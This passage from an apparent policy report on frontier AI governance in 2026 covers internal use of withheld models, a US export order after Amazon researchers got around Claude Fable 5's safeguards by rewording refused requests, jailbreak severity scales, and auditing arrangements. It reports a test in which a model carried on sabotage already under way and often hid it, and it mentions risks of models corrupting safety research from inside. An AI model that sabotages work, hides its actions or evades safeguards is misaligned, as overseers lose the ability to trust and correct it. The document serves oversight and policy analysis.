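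These sources know more than any outsider, and at least some were criticising their own employers, which makes them more credible than a marketing department. But they were anonymous, and the article does not name the models or give a failure rate. If most of the two dozen people had heard about the same few tests, their accounts are also not independent evidence. Mills pointed to mathematical proofs that unreleased models had helped to produce. Mathematicians can check those proofs, but skill at mathematics does not show that a model is hard to control.

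The warning would be much easier to check if an official asked employees which test they saw, which model was tested and how often it failed, then asked the company for the records. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The employees would need legal protection to speak about confidential tests.

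### The danger of using a model internally

Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but it does not protect anyone from what the model does inside the company. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so withholding the models involved would not have prevented it. OpenAI accepted in *Path to Astra* that unauthorised action is a risk during development as well as after release.

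Anthropic had described this risk on the day it announced Mythos Preview. Its public announcement focused on hackers, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considered how the model might harm the company from within, for example by distorting safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Staff were already using the model heavily for coding and other work, sometimes with little supervision. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with more capable models. It removed some details from the public version of the update, so outsiders cannot fully check how it reached its judgement.

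Tests before internal use may miss the problem. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting it work widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The paper also describes AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage research. The model did not start any sabotage by itself, but when testers gave it a task in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models and often concealed what it was doing. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that governments should rely less on tests before deployment and more on continuous monitoring.

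Anthropic was still using unreleased models in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff heavily used a model noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company said it had no plans to release this model and that it often trained exploratory models it did not intend to release.

A developer can reply that internal use is safer than a public launch because it involves far fewer people, and the company can watch everything the model does and stop it. That is a good answer to fears about criminals, provided nobody steals the model, but a weaker one to fears about unauthorised action, because a company may give its own model access to code, computers and research that no customer would let it touch. When Mills asked about the employees' fears, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't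 make it safe."

### How lawmakers have responded

Congress began with proposed rules that depended partly on release. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have made large developers disclose their risk tests before releasing a new model, a duty that would not have applied to a model the developer kept to itself. But the draft also required audits every six months by licensed auditors with full access to company systems, which could have covered internal models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft counted harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk if the action could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

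In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies that train the most capable models to report safety incidents and accept outside verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, they and eight other representatives wrote to House leaders, urging them to act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they noted that OpenAI had not known about the attack on Hugging Face for roughly a week, and argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a power to block unsafe models. If that power covered only releases, it would not apply to a model that a company used only internally.

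The Axios report on employees' fears moved some senators towards restricting development itself. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Mark Kelly calling for independent examiners inside the companies and Bernie Sanders calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Examiners would help to check the anonymous employees' account, whereas a pause would stop work on advanced models before anyone had checked it.

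Trahan's latest changes to the FRONTIER Act deal with internal use most directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This work happens inside a company, so the duties could apply even if the developer never released the resulting model. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, but Trahan may go ahead without him in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

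## The order against Claude Fable 5: acting on a warning from another company

In June 2026 the US government issued its first order restricting a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had called the model safe for general use, but officials instead believed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and said the government had explicitly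 approved the release.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

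On 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, officials called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and it risked criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The restriction applied even to its foreign staff, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

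The order was poorly suited to the problem Amazon had found, which was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It still let Americans use Fable 5, although an American criminal could exploit the bypass as easily as a foreign one. It also restricted Mythos 5, but some partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so the bypass gave no new reason to withhold it from them.

Worry about foreign access would explain both features better. Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. He could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their talks about the order.

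### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic to treat this release as the first test of the 2 June executive order, which set up a voluntary review.

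Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a single behaviour. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

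Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is narrower than it sounds, because the company already knew roughly what the researchers had done. Amazon had notified it, and Anthropic said in the same statement that it had read a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It may not have known why officials thought the matter so serious.

Anthropic's first statement also said only that the model had found a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left out this detail, which was the most relevant to an attack.

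The officials' account has a larger gap. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, but offered no evidence. Their claim would mean that Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, while Anthropic's account implies that the researchers got some routine help that the model was set up to refuse.

Critics raised objections that apply whichever account is true. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had cited powers that Congress did not design for models people use over the internet. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Ben Murphy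 of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon was an unusual source for a warning about Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion or more in the company according to Herrera and Nolan, or more than $8 billion according to AI Central's commentary *Investor and Informant*. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and, through its cloud service, sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

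Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it, so it loses money when Anthropic's best product goes offline, which makes its report more believable. It also sells rival models and could gain customers, but its interest as an investor and supplier was probably larger, since Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public. Amazon said that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it does not share the details. It did not say how dangerous it thought the bypass was.

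Accounts also differ on who started the conversation. Herrera and Nolan's sources described Jassy raising the subject himself, but Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The warning is less likely to have been a move against a competitor if Amazon was answering an official's question, so anyone judging it should find out which account is right.

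Officials had less need to trust Amazon's motives than they'd had to trust Anthropic's in April, because Fable 5 was on public sale and a government tester with Amazon's report could have tried the bypass without Anthropic's permission. There is no public record of anyone in government doing so in the day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter.

### Could weaker models do the same?

The first thing to check was whether weaker models already on sale could do what Fable 5 had done. If they could, taking Fable 5 offline would do little to hinder attackers.

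Anthropic ran this check on the flaws in Amazon's report and published the results on 30 June. It wrote that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also tried eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

No independent tester appears to have confirmed this. The closest outside check came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her the research paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused their direct request, so they reworded it and carried out several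 steps by hand.

Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work that any useful model should do. Her account supports Anthropic's description of the finding as modest, but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she did not report rerunning the tests.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter claiming that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other models could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. They could not have checked this particular result, although they knew what such models can generally do.

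CAISI is the body best placed to confirm Anthropic's comparison, but its opinion is known only through Anthropic. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This judgement does not address what weaker models can do. CAISI does not seem to have published anything on Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that, days after the 2 June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

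Anthropic's result is still fairly believable. Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison, so a false report would have been risky, and neither appears to have disputed the result in public.

Even a confirmed result would cover only the flaws in Amazon's paper, which may have been easy to find or exploit. To learn whether the bypass exposed the abilities that had worried officials since April, testers would need to try it on tasks that weaker models fail. On 100 flaws from the ExploitGym benchmark, for example, the earlier results suggest that a model of Mythos Preview's ability should exploit about 17 and the older Opus 4.6 about two. If Fable 5 with the bypass exploited about 17, the safeguards would have failed in the way officials feared. Testers would also need to record which model answered, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker one.

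### How well the safeguards held

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and undisguised attacks score 60 or more. A developer that blocks everything above 30 will still catch an attack disguised well enough to score only 40, but it will also block many harmless requests from programmers.

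Anthropic calls the zone between the two levels a safety margin, and argues that Amazon's bypass entered the margin without reaching anything dangerous. The design makes that plausible, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends, so its argument depends on the comparison with weaker models.

The margin also makes work harder for people who defend software. According to CyberScoop, security workers joked on launch day that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive tasks. In a separate post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs that exist anyway.

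Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card as showing that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak if AISI's method unlocked only a few behaviours, so an official should have asked AISI how many it unlocked.

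Anthropic had said at the launch that a jailbreak could happen, and it thought that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. US officials therefore had reason to expect jailbreaks before Amazon reported one. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released the model anyway. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can build.

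Independent evidence came in July, when the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results.

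| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If three in every 1,000 random attacks of this kind worked on Fable 5, a test of 1,000 attacks would still produce no successes about 5 per cent of the time. The true success rate is therefore probably below three in 1,000. However, FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, and a skilled team with new methods might do better. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had strengthened the classifiers, so the result does not show how the version Amazon used would have performed.

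### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks over the weekend after the order, but these had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June. The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during routine coding.

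On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning worldwide the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some US organisations therefore got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, several days before the public got Fable 5 back. This again suggests that officials cared a good deal about who was using the model.

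The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. It also stopped partners, including those abroad, from using Mythos 5 to repair software. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American AI. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been using Fable 5.

When Anthropic announced the return, it promised to give the US government early access to models that considerably advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic did not say who would decide which models qualify.

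In the June dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Early access would not have prevented the dispute, because by Anthropic's account the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed such a method on 30 June and said it was drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

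1. Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
2. Breadth: how many different harmful tasks does it unlock?
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort does someone need to turn it into an attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can other people find or obtain it?

Capability gain is the marginal capability that a jailbreak gives an attacker. The table scores Amazon's finding from the public evidence.

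| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic reports that weaker models did the same; nobody independent has confirmed it | Very low, if Anthropic is right |
| Breadth | Several flaws but one kind of task, with a single exploit demonstration | Low, though not tested widely |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moussouris describes several manual steps | Low |
| Discoverability | Amazon found it within two days of release, using ordinary requests | High |

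Capability gain should limit a jailbreak's overall score, because adding up the four scores can rate a harmless jailbreak the same as a dangerous one. On a scale of 0 to 3, this jailbreak might get 0, 1, 1 and 3, a total of 5. It would be harmless however many people discovered it, because they would gain nothing from it. A jailbreak that gave experts a dangerous new ability, but was narrow, laborious and almost impossible to find, might get 3, 1, 1 and 0, which is also 5. If the officials who spoke to Fox Business were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, this jailbreak's first two scores would be high and it would be severe.

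CNAS proposed a somewhat different scale on 26 June. Like Anthropic's, it measures how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is and how far it could spread. Its fourth measure is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one question, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's four questions do not cover depth separately, although a serious hacking attack usually takes many steps.

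Anthropic published an early draft of its scale soon after Fable 5 returned. IT Brief New Zealand describes one example from the draft, Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before its public disclosure would have been very valuable to attackers. The same jailbreak would now score nothing for capability gain, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

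This moving baseline is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but it can hide a gradual rise in danger. Each developer could release a model slightly better at hacking than its rivals' models and truthfully report only a small gain each time. Officials should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a similar four-part framework (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Version 1.0 scores each part from 0 to 3 and treats capability gain as decisive. It is open for comment until 21 December. The industry has thus largely kept Anthropic's approach, but developers wrote both frameworks, and each developer would benefit from a scale that rates its own failures as minor.

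A scale also helps only if someone reports the jailbreak. Jassy could speak directly to the Treasury secretary, but ordinary researchers may not have that kind of access. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that they have no safe and reliable way to tell developers what they find. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 with its June announcement.

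### Did April's warning lead to June's order?

Some commentators thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Gizmodo's headline implied that the company's hype had scared the government. Decent evidence supports part of this. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Yet in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 had matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview on the simulated company network. OpenAI had not described GPT-5.5 in such alarming terms, and the order did not cover its models.

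Officials had other reasons too. The White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation it believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the organisation was a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a global telecoms company when asked. The firm named in press reports denied any link with China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

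Secret NSA test results may have been behind that request, but none are public, and no established source has shown that a classified finding prompted the order. Warner's secondhand remark about Mythos and the classified systems came on 11 June, the day Jassy called Bessent, but the shared date doesn't show that the two are connected. Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* editor who had quoted the remark, later said it had lost crucial context as it spread online, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

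Anthropic's April warning probably made officials more likely to assume the worst about a jailbreak, but the dispute over foreign access better explains why they chose export controls. The government's caution also extended to OpenAI, which it asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That was a request, while the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

Anthropic's two positions on the models are consistent, because a model can be dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them. On 30 June the company repeated that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model. The positions would conflict only if Amazon's bypass had given ordinary users Mythos's abilities, and there is no public evidence that it did.

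Anthropic was less consistent about evidence. In April it asked governments and companies to prepare for a danger while admitting that some of its claims were difficult to verify. In June it objected when the government acted on evidence that the company could not examine properly. Anthropic can fairly reply that an order to withdraw a product requires stronger proof than advice to patch software, but the officials who received its April warning also had difficulty checking the evidence behind it.

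## Who should do the checking

In the dispute over Fable 5, the government relied on Amazon, and Anthropic relied on its own tests, so both sides depended on a company with something to gain. An organisation that neither side controlled could have settled much of the argument within days if it had already had access to the models, skilled staff and the right to publish.

Four kinds of checker could do the checking. Government institutes such as AISI test models with public money. Auditors work for the developer under a contract, as accountants do. Licensed verifiers are private organisations that would also work for the developer, but under a licence the state can revoke. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months. The European Commission is also studying this idea.

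The table compares the four. For licensed verifiers, it follows the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the safety bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

| | Government institute | Hired auditor | Licensed verifier | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The government, though the developer may have to consent | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, under current pledges |
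| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The developer | The developer | Varies |
| What may it see? | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Whatever the contract allows | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Potentially almost everything, within the host's limits |
| Can it publish? | Depends on the agreement and on ministers | Depends on the contract | The developer must publish the report, with redactions | Depends on the host |
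| What follows from a bad finding? | Advice to ministers | The developer decides | Recommended fixes and, if disaster is imminent, referral to the commerce secretary within 72 hours | The developer decides |

These arrangements can overlap. A state could license a verifier and also place it inside the company. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, Newsom asked experts in September whether California should require this.

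### The case for each arrangement

Government testers do not need developers' fees. They can use secret information and run the same test on rival companies' models. But they answer to politicians. CAISI lost two directors within months and stopped publishing its research, and the White House was able to interrupt AISI's access to American models. A minister who has already sided with or against a developer may also pressure the testers she employs.

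A hired auditor can start without a new law. The developer may also be more open with an auditor bound to secrecy than with a government that could order its product off the market. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Changing who pays auditors would not remove the pressure on them to stay on good terms with AI companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI but still needs developers to give it access again.

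Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies law and AI, has made the best-developed case for licensed verifiers. She first set out her proposal, which she calls "regulatory markets", in 2019 with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Under this proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a very low risk of mass casualties, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences.

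Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed a version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision, in which examiners look at how a bank manages risk overall. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned his idea into model legislation. Hadfield and Ball both start from the same two problems, that officials understand advanced models less well than the companies building them and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. A private verifier can hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests every month.

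Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom welcomed it as a step towards a competitive market of verifiers. But competition helps only if verifiers compete on accuracy, and a developer may choose a verifier for other reasons.

Embedded evaluators would be the most useful in the first days after a warning. Someone working inside Anthropic in early 2026 could have watched the staff test Mythos Preview, and would have known which tasks they chose, how often the model failed and how many of its reports were wrong. Officials could then have called someone on 7 April who already knew the evidence. The risk is that evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff come to share their views. Short fixed terms would help, as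 would having the evaluators appointed and employed by an outside body that can protect them.

### What an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* came out in January 2026, three months before the Mythos warning. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, wrote it with more than 40 contributors, including Ball and several people from METR. Not all the contributors endorse every claim in it. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit and what it could have missed.

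Its examples mostly concern claims that a model or company is safe. At the lowest level, for instance, an auditor might report finding "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" in three weeks of testing. The table applies the same levels to a claim that a model is dangerous.

| Assurance | Length and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could say about a danger claim |
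|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | The model did the dangerous task in the auditor's own tests |
| Moderate | Several months; samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | The developer also reported its own tests fairly and did not pick out the most alarming results |
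| High | Several years; all models, records and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | The warning also matches what staff were telling one another, and the developer has left out no important contrary result |
| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | All of this holds even if the developer was trying hard to deceive |

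Brundage and his co-authors describe the cost estimates as very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, about a hundred times the price of a moderate audit.

A limited audit is more useful for checking a danger claim than a safety claim. One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't do enough to bring the ability out. Brundage and colleagues say a limited audit would miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to elicit. A few weeks of work could therefore confirm the first of the five statements in a danger claim, the one about ability.

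An auditor can also test safeguards and compare models, but the developer's files won't show how many criminals would use the model or how quickly hospitals would patch their computers. To answer those questions, officials need help from police, intelligence agencies and the people who run the networks.

A moderate audit would have answered one of the main doubts about Mythos Preview. In this kind of audit, the auditors rerun a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and they look for cherry-picked results. They could also have drawn a random sample of the claimed flaws. Anthropic's own reviewers did not have a random sample.

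Such an audit takes months, but ministers want advice within days, so it would have to be under way before the developer issues a warning. The paper recommends that auditors repeat deep reviews, run extra checks after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and withdraw their conclusions once the facts behind them change. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release could also trigger an extra check.

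*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against judging a company by the one system it chooses to show. Developers keep many versions of their models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could confirm everything a company said about a withheld model and still not learn that the company's staff were using a more capable one every day.

The paper recommends limited assurance as a minimum for all advanced AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It said in January that high assurance might become feasible in early 2027, and very high assurance late that year, if companies and governments invested heavily. METR's six days at OpenAI were shorter than even a limited audit by the paper's standard, but its investigators saw internal records that many limited audits would not include.

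### When the developer chooses its own checker

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, makes the strongest objection to hired auditors and licensed verifiers. Under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. Strict verifiers would lose clients to lenient ones, so competition could lower standards.

Suppose two of ten qualified verifiers tend to say whatever the client wants to hear. A developer that can choose its verifier will hire one of those two every time. If an official assigns verifiers at random, the developer will get one of them only a fifth of the time. A developer that says its model is dangerous may want the verifier to agree, so the same conflict of interest could lead the verifier to exaggerate the danger.

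Credit ratings are the usual example of the danger in letting a company choose and pay its own checker. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities hired the agencies that rated them, and an agency that refused a top rating risked losing the business to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 per cent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities were later downgraded.

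The comparison with AI is imperfect. The rating agencies' mathematical models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, so an honest agency could have made many of the same mistakes. Ratings can also be checked clearly against outcomes, because borrowers eventually repay or default. But if a developer withholds a model and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the auditor who confirmed the danger was right.

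The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of employees in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

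Embedded evaluators would be in a better position because the developer would not employ them. But testers of AI models are still developing their standards, while aircraft inspectors already have detailed ones. The Boeing case is most relevant to governments that think legal powers are enough, because the FAA could have demanded almost any document but lacked staff who knew which ones to ask for. A government that hands AI testing to private verifiers will still need its own experts to check their work.

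The best evidence about who should choose and pay the checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants that had to pay for a pollution audit every year. Normally, each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

For two years, the economists changed the rules for 233 of the plants, picked at random. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then remeasured a random sample of the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

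Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they expected accurate reports to reach the regulator.

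The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of the lottery from the effects of the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus. Pollution is also much easier to check than a model's abilities. Competent teams testing the same model may get very different results if one has better tools, whereas competent technicians should get similar readings from the same chimney. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few organisations have the skill to test them, so a lottery might have only three or four names in it.

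Repeat measurements would probably transfer best to AI. An institute such as AISI could rerun a random sample of a private auditor's tests, so auditors would know that it might catch a careless or flattering result. This would take far fewer public testers than checking every model from scratch.

Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can reply that it limits the conflict of interest without assigning verifiers. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the industry to get a licence, and it would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The report would have to state any important limits on what the verifier could see. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were really independent. These protections are useful, but a developer could still decline to rehire a verifier it disliked.

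Hadfield's ideas can also withstand the objection, because a market for private regulators does not require each company to pick its own. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that she was one of the four experts who advised Newsom on his new safety proposals. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, suggest that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Similarly, at the high level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors could not take payment from the company they audit.

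*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay for any damage that results, and one that exaggerates it may lose the customer to a cheaper competitor. Insurers would therefore have a reason to avoid both mistakes, while it isn't clear that hired auditors or licensed verifiers would.

Insurance would work less well for a model that the developer withholds. The insurer would base its price on the harm the model might cause inside the company, so the price would be weak evidence of what would happen if the public had it. Insurers also have almost no past AI disasters from which to estimate losses, and a large enough disaster could cost more than an insurer can pay.

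### Whether the law covers danger claims

Lawmakers have mostly worried about companies that call a dangerous model safe. The table shows which laws and promises could also catch a company that exaggerated a danger.

| Law or promise | Status in early December 2026 | Claims that a model is safe | Claims that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Main purpose | False statements in release reports only |
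| California SB 53 | In force | Main purpose | Bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Main purpose | Not a main purpose |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, taking effect in stages | If the developer orders an audit | Only indirectly |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Through company controls and auditors | Not directly |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on evaluators | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, if the evaluators may speak |

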